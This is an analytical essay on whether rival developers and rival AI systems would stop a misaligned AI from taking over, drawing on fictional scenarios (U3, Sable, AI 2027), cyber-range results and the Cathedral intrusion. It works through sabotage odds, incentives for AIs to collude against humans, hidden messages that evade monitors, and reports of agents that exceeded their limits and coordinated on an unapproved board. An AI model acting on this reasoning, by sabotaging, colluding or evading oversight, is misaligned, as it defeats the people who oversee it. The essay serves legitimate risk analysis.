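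*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time were 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own research and 41 times what Google saw. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If the length of messy tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, say, instead of every 3.6, a developer with a four-month lead can handle tasks only 1.5 times as long as its rivals can.

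A leader may also decline to use its advantage. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, when only the Americans had nuclear weapons. The American monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and the United States didn't use it to take over the world. A misaligned AI might have no such scruples, which is one reason its short lead could be more dangerous than a government's long one.

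But a follower can be dangerous without catching up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the Chinese model that Barry puts six to seven months behind on cyber ability. In an Epoch experiment, it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that users hadn't yet received. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. U3's surviving rivals might likewise have been able to do real damage to its hidden computers, even if they were much less capable than U3.

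The lead needed depends on how long the slow steps take. U3 takes three or four months from its takeover of OpenMind's data centres in March to the start of the war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's test compares the time an attack takes with the competitors' lag plus the time they need to prepare a defence. By that test, a four-month lag is just about enough, even if the American competitors could prepare a defence overnight. But U3 also has to stock bases on every major continent and get an engineered disease ready, and it relies on companies staffed by people to do this. If late deliveries or failed experiments stretched the preparations to ten months, the American competitors would have six months to prepare after reaching U3's March level, and the Chinese company would have three. Sable depends on sabotage because its preparations take years.

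## Whether rival systems could be held back or would join in

A four-month lead is barely long enough for an attack as quick as U3's. An AI system that needs more time can slow its competitors down, as Sable does, or make a deal with their systems, as Agent-5 does with DeepCent-2. The success of sabotage depends mainly on how well AI companies defend their computers, and two events in late 2026 provide some evidence about those defenses. There is much less evidence about how AI systems with different goals would treat one another.

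### What sabotage would take

Sable has to hold back every company that might catch up in time, whereas a thief can pick whichever company has the worst security. If Sable ruins four competitors' training runs and misses a fifth, the fifth may build a system that can fight back. Sable also has to find out which companies are close to catching up, and companies hide their best unreleased models.

Sable then has to keep sabotaging its competitors for months. If five competitors each start an important training run every two months, spoiling all of them for a year takes 30 operations. If each operation has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all 30 do is about 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it's about 74%. In reality the operations would affect one another. A flaw in software that all five companies use might let Sable into all of them, while a discovery at one company would probably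 put the other four on guard.

Developers who notice a problem may not know its cause, however. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong with them, so interference can be mistaken for an ordinary setback. This unpredictability also makes it hard for Sable to tell whether its sabotage has done enough, because it can't be sure how good a competitor's model would otherwise have been. It could destroy the data centre instead, but then everyone would know there had been an attack.

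### Two security cases from late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. Its hardest simulated network so far, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a security company helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Nobody deliberately left a way in. AISI told the models to take control of the research part of the network, without further guidance.

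AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

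An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. On this task, a lead of less than a year was enough to go from never succeeding to always succeeding. In April 2026, AISI reported that the best result on an earlier and much weaker network was three successes in ten attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A small ratio in general ability, like the 2.2 that a four-month lead gives under steady doubling, can evidently come with a much larger difference in what systems can break into.

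But Zorz notes that no people or AI systems were defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. The network had automated protection but no security staff. It was also small, with no real users, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual defences, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could have improved the results.

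The models beat a carefully designed network, but nobody was monitoring it, so the test couldn't measure how well a model hides. Sable has to beat companies whose staff are watching, and remain unnoticed for months.

The other case involved a real AI company with people on duty. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic allows outside researchers to look for weaknesses in this way. The agents got in through ordinary business software from outside suppliers, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral says the agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.

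Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems but said they never reached its model weights or source code. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the agents' access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was.

This only partly supports a story like Sable's. Cathedral's agents took less than a day to get the kind of salary details and private messages that Sable would need to cause scandals and turn researchers against their employers. They would have had to hide for much longer to spoil a training run. Their failure to reach the weights doesn't prove that the weights were safe, because Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, which a hostile intruder would not do.

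Nobody in either case tried to ruin a training run, attacked several developers at once, or faced a defender using an equally capable AI system. In a sabotage story, the attacker has to succeed in all three situations.

### Whether defenders with similar AI could keep up

Competitors a few months apart have similar AI systems, so a company that Sable attacked would have something nearly as capable to guard its network. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, doubts that similar AI helps defenders as much as attackers, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He reasons that an attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI system that tries one gets clear feedback, which defenders often lack. Defenders also work on systems in daily use, where a bad repair can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has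 to weigh each action, which slows the defence.

An AI company has the same difficulty. If it lets a defensive AI stop any training run that looks suspicious, false alarms will waste some of the most expensive computing in the world. If people have to approve each decision, the defensive AI can't respond as fast as the attacker. Chismon's agency is building AI defences for British government networks and says that making them safe to run on their own is still unsolved.

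His argument applies best to break-ins, which have a clear moment of success. It applies less well to secretly making a competitor's model worse, where the attacker gets poor feedback too. Defenders can also do much before anyone attacks. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC said that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, although they expected one.

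A developer can also use an attacking model to test its own network. At $168 a run, repeating a test like AISI's every day would cost about $61,000 a year on a network as small as Zero Energy. A developer's real network is far larger, but daily testing would still cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a leading model.

Who gets the best model first matters more. In August 2026, OpenAI gave approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Days earlier, it had delayed its next model, Astra, because of that model's hacking ability. So outside defenders got a model that later failed every run on Zero Energy, while OpenAI held one that would succeed. OpenAI had good reason to be careful, and a model that is poor at attacking may still be useful for defence. But if Astra had been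 misaligned and had escaped OpenAI's control, almost everyone trying to stop it would have had a weaker model.

The developers that Sable can sabotage most easily are too far behind to matter. It most needs to hold back the other leading developers, which are harder to sabotage than most companies because they have unreleased models of their own and can switch off the safeguards.

Current models also fail completely against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% of each group. Neither model solved any in the top group, called Elite. A far more capable system might, and Sable is supposed to be that capable on its first night. But after its escape, it has to start work on its competitors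 with a hundredth as many chips.

### Governments as saboteurs

Sable and U3 sabotage other people's AI projects, but people could also sabotage the projects developing Sable and U3. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and two technology executives expect governments to disable any foreign project that seems likely to give its owner control of the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other.

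In this argument, a government sees that another country is close to superintelligence. That country can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Both outcomes threaten the government's survival, so it has a reason to act before it knows which one is coming. It can begin with spying, move on to secret sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres or threaten other targets.

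Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country could do little to protect its data centres. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and an enemy could sabotage it during construction. Even a buried data centre needs staff, and some of them might work for the other side. A single alarmed government could therefore stop a project, so no country could move faster than the most worried power allowed. The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

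Sabotage by states is less effective in *AI 2027* than Hendrycks and colleagues expect. American cyberattacks only delay DeepCent, whose data centre is cut off from outside networks, and officials hold back from bombing the data centre. The two accounts differ more over how far governments would go than over what they could do. If no government will risk a war over a data centre, isolation and good security protect a project much better than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose.

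Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that governments might not be worried enough about losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could accept a risk of losing control above 10% if the alternative was falling behind. A government that accepts such odds for its own project is unlikely to bomb someone else's merely for being unsafe, and would act only because it feared losing the race.

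The U3 and Sable stories hardly use this check, with some justification, because sabotage by states works against a large, visible project whose system hasn't escaped. Sable makes its leap in one night, and even its makers don't notice, so a foreign government has no warning. U3 takes months, which gives spies a better chance of noticing. But once copies of U3 are running in small clusters around the world, destroying OpenMind's data centres would no longer stop it. China also has a stolen copy that it wants to use.

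A misaligned AI could also exploit the threat of attack. U3 starts a war with forged intelligence, and governments that had agreed to attack dangerous AI projects would be easier to fool this way. A few convincing reports about a competitor's data centre might lead them to bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that check a site without revealing its secrets. Inspections would make false reports less convincing, as long as no misaligned system controlled them.

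### The hope that AI systems would expose one another

If neither companies nor governments can be sure of stopping a competitor's project, several powerful AI systems may exist at once. Many people find this reassuring because they expect the systems to watch one another. Their argument has five premises:

- AI systems that don't share people's goals don't share one another's goals either.
- Each system therefore stands to lose if another takes over.
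- A system that learns of a plot does better by reporting it than by joining in.
- At least one system learns of the plot in time.
- People believe the report and act on it.

*AI safety by rivalry* in this form doesn't require any of the systems to be good. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a LessWrong essay, describes how people might try to arrange it by putting each system in situations where it has to betray someone and setting the rewards so that it usually betrays another AI. The essay argues that the plan would fail, mainly because an AI would gain more by joining a plot against humans than by reporting it.

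The first premise seems the safest, but leading developers use similar methods and data, and followers copy leaders through distillation and theft, so their systems might end up with similar unintended goals. Stolen copies of U3 are the extreme case, because they have the same goals and could cooperate without bargaining. A competitor's system trained largely on the outputs of the leader's system would not be a fully independent check on it.

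Different goals don't guarantee that a system loses when another one takes over, because the winner may share. Suppose that control of everything is worth 1 to a misaligned system. If it joins a plot, it gets a share *s* with probability *q*, and nothing if the plot fails. If it reports the plot, people reward it with *r*. It does better by joining if

*q* × *s* > *r*.

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 give themselves a 10% chance of taking over the world. If each expected half of the proceeds, joining would be worth an expected 5% of everything there is. People would have to offer an informer more than that, which they aren't likely to do. The essay compares the rewards people do offer to two extra paperclips for a system that is negotiating over galaxies.

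The calculation changes for a system with modest wants. If 1% of all resources would satisfy it almost completely, a guaranteed 1% is far better than a 10% chance of half. The inequality assumes that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and nobody knows whether that would be true of a misaligned AI. The system would also have to trust people to give it the promised share. They might decide that an AI which knew so much about the plot was too dangerous to keep running. The system could avoid some of this risk by accusing the other system without admitting anything about itself.

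A competitor's system would have trouble learning of the plot in time. Agent-3 catches Agent-4 from inside the same company, but a competitor's system is outside, where security against saboteurs also blocks honest observers. Cathedral's agents could read messages about Anthropic's advanced models but didn't come close to accessing the weights, so they couldn't have checked whether those models were misaligned. If developers are well enough protected to survive a system like Sable, their systems probably can't see enough of one another to act as monitors, unless the companies or their governments agree to let them.

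A warning also has to persuade people, and officials ignore Claudius's warning because of its source. The problem may get worse if competing systems make accusations freely. A misaligned system gains by accusing an aligned one, so honest and dishonest systems will both raise alarms. People would then need a neutral test, but even the neutral test between Agent-4 and Elara-3 gives ambiguous results.

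### Why they might bargain with each other instead

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that several unfriendly projects might compromise and take off together, and the LessWrong essay explains how they could. The essay begins with two ideas it describes as plausible but unnecessary.

The first idea is that AI systems' ways of making decisions should converge as the systems improve, because there is usually one best decision for a given goal and situation. Each system could then predict another's choice by looking at its own reasoning, much as you could predict an exact copy of yourself. A system that decided to cooperate and divide the gains fairly could infer that the others would decide the same, so they could conspire without communicating. Secretly planning to cheat wouldn't help, because the others would have made the same plan and all of them would lose the gains from cooperating. People can't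 take part because they don't reason in this way and can't model systems that do.

This requires the systems to be extraordinarily similar. Two systems that both reason well may still disagree about what division is fair, particularly if one is much stronger. If each can predict the other only 90% of the time, cheating becomes possible again. The idea may describe superintelligences, but it gives little guidance about systems only somewhat better than human experts.

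The second idea is that AI systems can inspect one another's code, build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of theirs, and hand over their resources to it. The bargain in *AI 2027* works this way. The systems must first know how to give an AI exactly the goals they choose, which people don't know how to do, but the essay expects superintelligences to work it out.

Until AI systems solve alignment, a misaligned AI faces much the same problem as its makers. Sable spends most of its story unable to improve itself for fear of changing its own goals. Two systems at that stage couldn't build a successor that both trusted, and neither could read the other's intentions from its weights. Cooperation through a shared successor therefore comes late. Setting AI systems against each other has the best chance of working before then, in a period that may exist when they can catch one another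 plotting but can't yet make binding agreements.

The essay's main argument doesn't depend on either idea. It says that powerful groups that dislike each other often exploit a weaker one together, as rival colonial empires did, and attributes this to communication. For example, a tribe might try to play two colonial powers against each other by offering one of them an exclusive deal. The tribe meets each power only occasionally, while the powers talk constantly and share a background. By the next meeting, the powers have discovered the scheme, made each other better offers and agreed on how to divide the land. The tribe loses because it is absent from most of the discussions, even though the two powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

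The comparison is a good one if AI systems can talk to each other, because they could exchange far more information than people could follow. But competing companies have no reason to connect their most secret systems. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 and its American counterpart can make contact because both governments have given them wide powers. The essay replies that AI systems could hide messages in ordinary text or code that only another advanced system would recognise. People might pay one system to report such messages, but the first message it reads might give it a good reason to change sides.

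The Spanish relied on local allies to conquer Mexico and Peru, which suggests another way people could lose. It may be easier for AI systems to divide people, as Agent-4 does in the 2026 scenario, than for people to divide AI systems.

### What the OpenAI incident shows about cooperation

The best-known real case of AI agents cooperating against their instructions is the 2026 incident at OpenAI. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* summarises METR's reconstruction, in which agents given an impossible task looked for a way out and ended up working together on an unapproved message board.

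Their reasons were practical. One agent reasoned that helping another wouldn't advance its own task, but that the group might find a route everyone could use if someone had time to look. Some agents also began to suspect that an impostor was posting on the board. They behaved like separate parties who shared an interest but weren't sure whom to trust. This fits the essay's claim that AI systems don't need loyalty to conspire, but it also suggests that their cooperation could be fragile.

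OpenAI later built a test based on the incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0.0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found Astra exceeding its limits in other situations.

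Neither the incident nor OpenAI's test involved models from different companies. The agents were alike, had similar tasks and gained from the same escape, so cooperation was about as easy as it could be. Both cases are therefore weak evidence about whether an Anthropic model would report an OpenAI model that it caught plotting, or keep quiet in return for something. To find out, researchers would have to let models supervise both copies of themselves and competitors' models, offer the supervisors something for their silence, and compare how often they reported real and invented offences. Even then, the results would apply to current models, whereas the essay's argument is about systems far more capable than people.

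### When some of the rivals are aligned

All of this assumes that every system is misaligned. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that its author had chosen too easy a target. The reader argued that AI systems that are at least partly aligned would form a natural coalition, because human welfare gives them an obvious goal to agree on. Misaligned systems would have no such shared goal. They might band together in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War, but they would probably turn on one another if they won.

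An aligned system doesn't need a reward for reporting a takeover plot, because it wants to stop the plot, and offering it a share of the galaxy won't keep it quiet. It can also promise to look after people without their having to monitor it, provided they can tell that it is aligned.

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one builds an aligned system. If each of five developers has an independent 50% chance of doing so, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds and the same chance that at least one fails. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one success is 67%, and at least one failure is almost certain. But developers who use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together, and if their results were perfectly correlated, having five developers would be no safer than having one.

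The aligned system also has to be strong enough to affect the outcome. Competition doesn't make the leader's system more likely to be aligned, and an aligned system that trails the leader may have only a few months to persuade people or defend them. It might find allies among the misaligned systems, because a leader that could defeat any one competitor might still lose to all of them together. The weaker systems therefore have a reason to combine against the leader whatever their goals. The Western Allies fought alongside Stalin's Soviet Union for a similar reason.

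An alliance of that kind could save people from the leader, but its misaligned members would expect something in return. The aligned system might also concede a great deal to avoid a war, as Elara-3 does, so a coalition strong enough to fight the leader might still be unwilling to. The stories of 2025 give little idea of how strong or how willing to fight a coalition would be if several systems were aligned, because *AI 2027* has only one aligned system and Clymer's aligned systems never act together.

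## Whether the stories bring back the lone unopposed agent

U3 and Sable each end up ruling the planet alone, although both stories begin with several competing developers. In *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, a second system survives long enough to bargain.

| Story | Leader's lead | Rival developers | Rival AI systems | Does a rival change the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
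| U3 | 4 months over American companies, 7 over a Chinese one | Keep racing until the war | U3 replaces some and leaves the best-defended ones alone | No, but rivals make U3 attack sooner |
| Sable | Unknown even to its makers | Sable sabotages them | None ever matches Sable | No |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 3 months over DeepCent | The American ones drop out of the story and DeepCent keeps going | DeepCent-2 makes a deal with Agent-5 | Not for people, who die anyway |
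| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | None by December 2027 | The president closes the American ones, and DeepCent catches up | DeepCent-2 makes a deal with Safer-4 | Partly, since it takes a share of space |
| 2026 scenario | 1 month over American companies | Two of them merge and get most of the leader's computing power | Elara-3 makes a deal with two misaligned systems | Yes, people keep Earth |

Three claims about the lone-agent picture are easy to confuse:

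- Only one highly capable AI system exists.
- Other capable systems exist, but they don't affect the result.
- The result for people is the same however many systems exist.

Someone who thinks the number of powerful AI systems makes no difference to how people fare may still expect many such systems to affect what happens. That view differs from the lone-agent picture.

Sable is the only highly capable system in its story. Three inventions put it in that position on the first night, and it uses sabotage to stay there. In Clymer's story, other capable systems exist. They don't change the result, but they change how people lose, because U3 attacks early and violently to stay ahead of them.

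The race ending of *AI 2027* illustrates the claim that the number of systems makes no difference. Two misaligned systems divide the world, and people die just as they would have under one. The 2026 scenario is a counterexample, because people there keep Earth with Elara-3's help.

The stories of U3 and Sable bring back the lone agent, but no longer as a starting assumption. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to stop improvements from spreading between AI systems. Sable has to corrupt other companies' training runs to get the same result, and U3 depends on the systems it couldn't hack staying out of the way.

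### Removing the rivals, or making one of them equal

If OpenMind had no competitors in the story, it could pause to clear out U3's malware, and U3 could wait for governments and companies to hand over power voluntarily. It would be easier for U3 to win, but Clymer would have more trouble explaining why people let it get so far.

Without rival developers, Sable's story would lose even more. Most of the sabotage would go, and so would one purpose of the pandemic, which is to stop isolated laboratories from training a competitor. Sable could hide on its 2,000 GPUs for as long as it liked.

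Without rivals, Galvanic would also have less excuse to continue, and it could save everyone by stopping. Three passages in the book depend on the presence of rivals. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the book quotes a passage about letting AI reason in vectors instead of words, in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies can't refuse such a discovery because "they'd fall behind their competitors if they did". In another passage, Galvanic notices the danger and stops, but a less careful company continues. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, quotes a third in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), in which officials argue about whether to have the AI build a smarter one before other countries do. The cautious side prevails until a foreign intelligence service steals a copy of the AI and more reckless people run it.

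Both plots therefore depend heavily on rival companies to make people hurry, but they hardly need rival AI systems. Removing Claudius from the U3 story would only remove one of the warnings that officials ignore.

The opposite change is to make one rival as strong as the winner. Suppose Arthropodic had caught up by March 2026, and Claudius was as capable as U3 and still aligned. Officials might still ignore its accusation against U3, but Claudius could help in ways that don't depend on anyone believing it. It could examine the forged intelligence that starts the war, work on treatments for the disease and search satellite images for U3's bases. Clymer would have to explain why Claudius failed at all three.

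He could have the war destroy Arthropodic's data centres, but then U3 would have to steer Chinese missiles towards one American company and away from another. He could also make Claudius misaligned and have U3 offer it a share, which would make the story resemble *AI 2027*.

Suppose a second company makes the same three inventions as Sable's developer and runs its own system on 200,000 GPUs in the same week. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument, that system would also have strange goals and would probably escape. Sable could not then stop it by corrupting the second company's training runs, because it would already have left. Two hidden AIs would be stealing money and chips from the same places. If they fought, people might notice the damage and look for the cause.

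An agreement between the two systems would be quieter but hard to enforce. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the book's website, suggests that several AIs might build one successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds. Sable can't safely do either for its first three years, because it doesn't yet know how to build a mind with goals of its choosing. The plot would therefore need a three-year truce between two systems that couldn't verify each other's intentions. Such a truce may be possible, but none of the book's three story chapters covers one.

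### The dispute between Collier and Harms

Collier thought it mattered for policy that the book assumes a single AI that no other system can counter. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and she argued that such a strict rule follows only from a very specific set of beliefs. If other systems could counter a dangerous one, milder measures might be enough.

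Collier also said that the story needs AI to go quickly from worse than human to better than human at most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares give this idea two sentences in their introduction and don't defend it. When Yudkowsky saw an earlier version of her review, he replied that his arguments didn't depend on such a leap, but Collier disagreed.

Harms answered that the book's argument doesn't depend on a leap in capability or on a single AI. He pointed out that Sable can't improve itself much until people have already lost, and said that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way on purpose. He granted that an extremely fast leap might let the first AI seize everything, and thought this was Yudkowsky's default guess. But he saw no reason why several systems couldn't take off at about the same time, which is the premise of his own novel *Crystal Society* (2016).

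He cited two passages as evidence. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story with "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences" around the world, all waiting until an attack would succeed. On the website, they say that whether a single dominant AI will emerge "seems like a hard call".

Both quotations are accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently regard a lone winner as a real possibility, not only a convenience for the plot. On the same page of the website as the "hard call" remark, they find it plausible that one AI will make a breakthrough, use its first-mover advantage and control the world. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also defends using a single Sable as partly a matter of realism.

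In a footnote to the "hard call" page, Yudkowsky and Soares define "a single AI" as any amount of powerful machinery that "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". Separate copies that work towards the same end count as pieces of one AI. By this definition, thousands of machine intelligences waiting to act on an agreed day might also be one AI, at least until they won. Whether there is one AI or many therefore depends on how well the systems cooperate, which can't be determined by counting systems or companies.

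Clara Collier, replying to Harms in the comments on his post, asked why all of Sable's copies should stay perfectly aligned with one another throughout the takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares have a central copy direct the others, but these work for months on different jobs in different companies. If some drifted out of alignment, Sable would face rivals as capable as its remaining copies and with inside knowledge of the plan.

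Collier also conceded that she had overstated the required leap. She still thought the story made sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems, since Sable wakes up one night with the ability and desire to escape and take over the world within months.

Another commenter replied that Sable is less novel than this suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that AI models were already thinking about how to avoid retraining in 2024, so Sable is only the first to succeed. The commenter added that three big technical advances in one generation aren't unusual, and thought one could list about as many between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A third participant thought a corrected version of Collier's point still held. When Sable starts to think in a new way on page 123, it becomes more capable and escapes its monitors at the same moment, which might not have happened in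 a more gradual story.

Harms is right that the book's argument allows for many AIs, and Collier's answer doesn't defend her original claim about a single one. The danger may not depend on the leap she objects to, but the story does, because the leap leaves Sable without equals. In November 2026, OpenAI took eight days to match Anthropic's record on Epoch's index. In a field that close, a gradual version of the story would start with several systems of roughly Sable's ability, a problem that AI in Context's retelling never solves.

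### What the two made of *AI 2027*

Collier's review contrasted the book with *AI 2027*, where people get many chances to catch the competing AIs. Harms thought the review misread the scenario. As far as he could tell, its competing AIs matter only because the race makes everything harder for people.

In AI 2027, DeepCent-2 adds pressure and negotiates a share of the future in both endings, but it never protects anyone from the leading system. Agent-3, the AI that catches Agent-4, belongs to the same company. Collier is right that people get chances, but those chances don't come from competition between AIs.

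Collier explained in the comments that she had instead meant that people in *AI 2027* fail for believable human reasons and others in their position might have succeeded, whereas in the book, as she reads it, nobody could have. The committee's six-to-four vote supports her reading of *AI 2027*, because one changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the decision.

Her reading of the book is less well supported. Harms had already pointed out that Galvanic, too, has time to notice the warning signs. The disaster looks inevitable in Yudkowsky and Soares's account partly because many developers would all have to stop.

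Kraus's review of the book for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), comes closer than Collier does to arguing that having many AI agents could protect people. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent agents by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that many of them might resist any single agent that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude, but Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

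Kraus also complains that the rest of the world stands still around Sable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet there are no meaningful laws on AI, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI came out in November 2026, which allows a rough check on this. By then OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies, and a British government institute was testing how well new models could break into networks. Officials in that world would surely suspect an AI sooner than the officials in Sable's, so Kraus seems right that people would notice more. But Harms also seems right that noticing might not be enough. Harms had written that warnings arrive as a steady trickle, none blatant enough to make most developers change course, and the leading companies did release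 stronger models after the OpenAI incident.

### A thousand AIs and none that cares

The claim that the number of AIs makes no difference is older than the book. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds in part to Yudkowsky's earlier argument that creating many equally powerful AIs with different goals isn't enough to keep people safe. One of his worries was that the AIs would cooperate so closely that they functioned as one. The post adds that AIs might keep one another in check and still treat people as an unchecked government would.

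Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest answer in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, also on the book's website. They say a thousand AIs are no help if each cares about slightly different strange things. If people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they write, it might be worth making many and hoping the good ones would win humanity a tenth of the universe. They think people are nowhere near able to make even one in ten good.

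Even a chance well below one in ten adds up over enough independent attempts. If each of a thousand AIs had a 0.1% chance of caring about people in the right way, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But a thousand independent attempts are unlikely. Rodriguez quotes Kokotajlo's estimate that one to five companies would each run a million copies of one to three top systems, leaving about ten minds to decide almost everything. The chance that at least one of ten minds cares about people in the right way is about 1% if each has a 0.1% chance, and 89% if each has a 20% chance.

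Having more AIs makes little difference if alignment is almost hopeless, but a great deal if it is merely hard, provided that the attempts to align them are independent and an aligned one would be strong enough to matter. The claim that a second or third AI would be useless therefore depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares argue about alignment in other chapters, and a reader who doubts those chapters has no separate reason to accept it.

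If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that peace between AIs needn't extend to people. One might hope that AIs with property rights would respect human property too, since robbing people would make an AI look untrustworthy to the others. The book answers that the others might not see this as theft, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. Two AIs could keep every agreement with each other and still divide up the Earth as though nobody owned it.

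If Anyone Builds It also questions whether people could hold power by rewarding AIs for informing on one another. It compares this to children who rule a city of sociopaths and pay them from a treasure chest to report one another's plots. The arrangement works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. In its account, the pressure would be worst while AIs were helping people build an aligned superintelligence, because misaligned AIs would never get another chance at power once it was finished. On this view, mutual checks could work well for years and then fail when people needed them most.

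### What a one-winner story can prove

Yudkowsky and Soares can safely predict that a person will lose to Stockfish because chess has two players, they start with equal pieces, and everyone knows which player is stronger.

Without those conditions, the result is less certain. A fairly good amateur can beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts without its queen, so a large enough advantage in resources can make up for a large gap in skill. Clymer gives U3 both advantages, comparing it to a grandmaster who is also a queen up. Sable has no such advantage in resources after its escape, since Galvanic has a hundred times as many GPUs.

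Adding a second engine makes a bigger difference, because someone who copies the moves of an engine as strong as Stockfish will usually draw against it, even without understanding them. This works because a chess engine is built to win for whoever is using it. An engine with a different, hidden goal could lead its user into a lost position, and the user wouldn't know until too late. The comparison therefore shows that people alone would lose. To show that a second AI wouldn't change this, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to claim that no AI would ever be on people's side, and chess provides no evidence about that.

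Another commenter on Harms's post noted that teams of people and chess programs now make more mistakes than the programs do alone. A person with a loyal second engine therefore does best by obeying it. If the same becomes true of defending the world, even people with a loyal AI could survive only by leaving the decisions to it, as they come close to doing with Elara-3.

The general objection, as Collier put it, is that taking over the world is "a two-place function", meaning that it depends on the opposition as well as on the AI. No fixed level of intelligence is enough, because people and other AIs may respond well or badly. She also reported that the biologists she asked were very sceptical of the engineered diseases in such stories, because the work would need many rounds of slow experiments. If they are right, an AI would need more time, giving its rivals longer to catch up.

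The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a comparison that suits a world of many AIs better than chess does. It imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board. Nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end, but it's safe to predict that the humans, who stand for the AIs, would soon hold the real power. The prediction doesn't depend on how many humans live there or whether they get along.

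The fate of the mice depends on what the powerful residents want. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people protect some animals by law, according to human values and tastes. If a few powerful residents were devoted to the mice, the mice would still lose control of the city but might live very comfortably. People fare roughly this way under Able in the amateur story's first ending. The mouse city therefore supports the prediction that people would lose control much more strongly than the prediction that they would die.

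Yudkowsky and Soares say that this kind of prediction isn't certain, and Harms went further in his exchange with Collier. He agreed with her that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He wrote that it might be an easy call that a godlike AI with the wrong goals would crush humanity, but that it isn't easy to predict how good people will be at alignment when someone first builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the number of powerful AIs as a hard call, so the easy call covers only the last stage, when an AI or a group of AIs, all with the wrong goals, is already far stronger than everyone who might resist.

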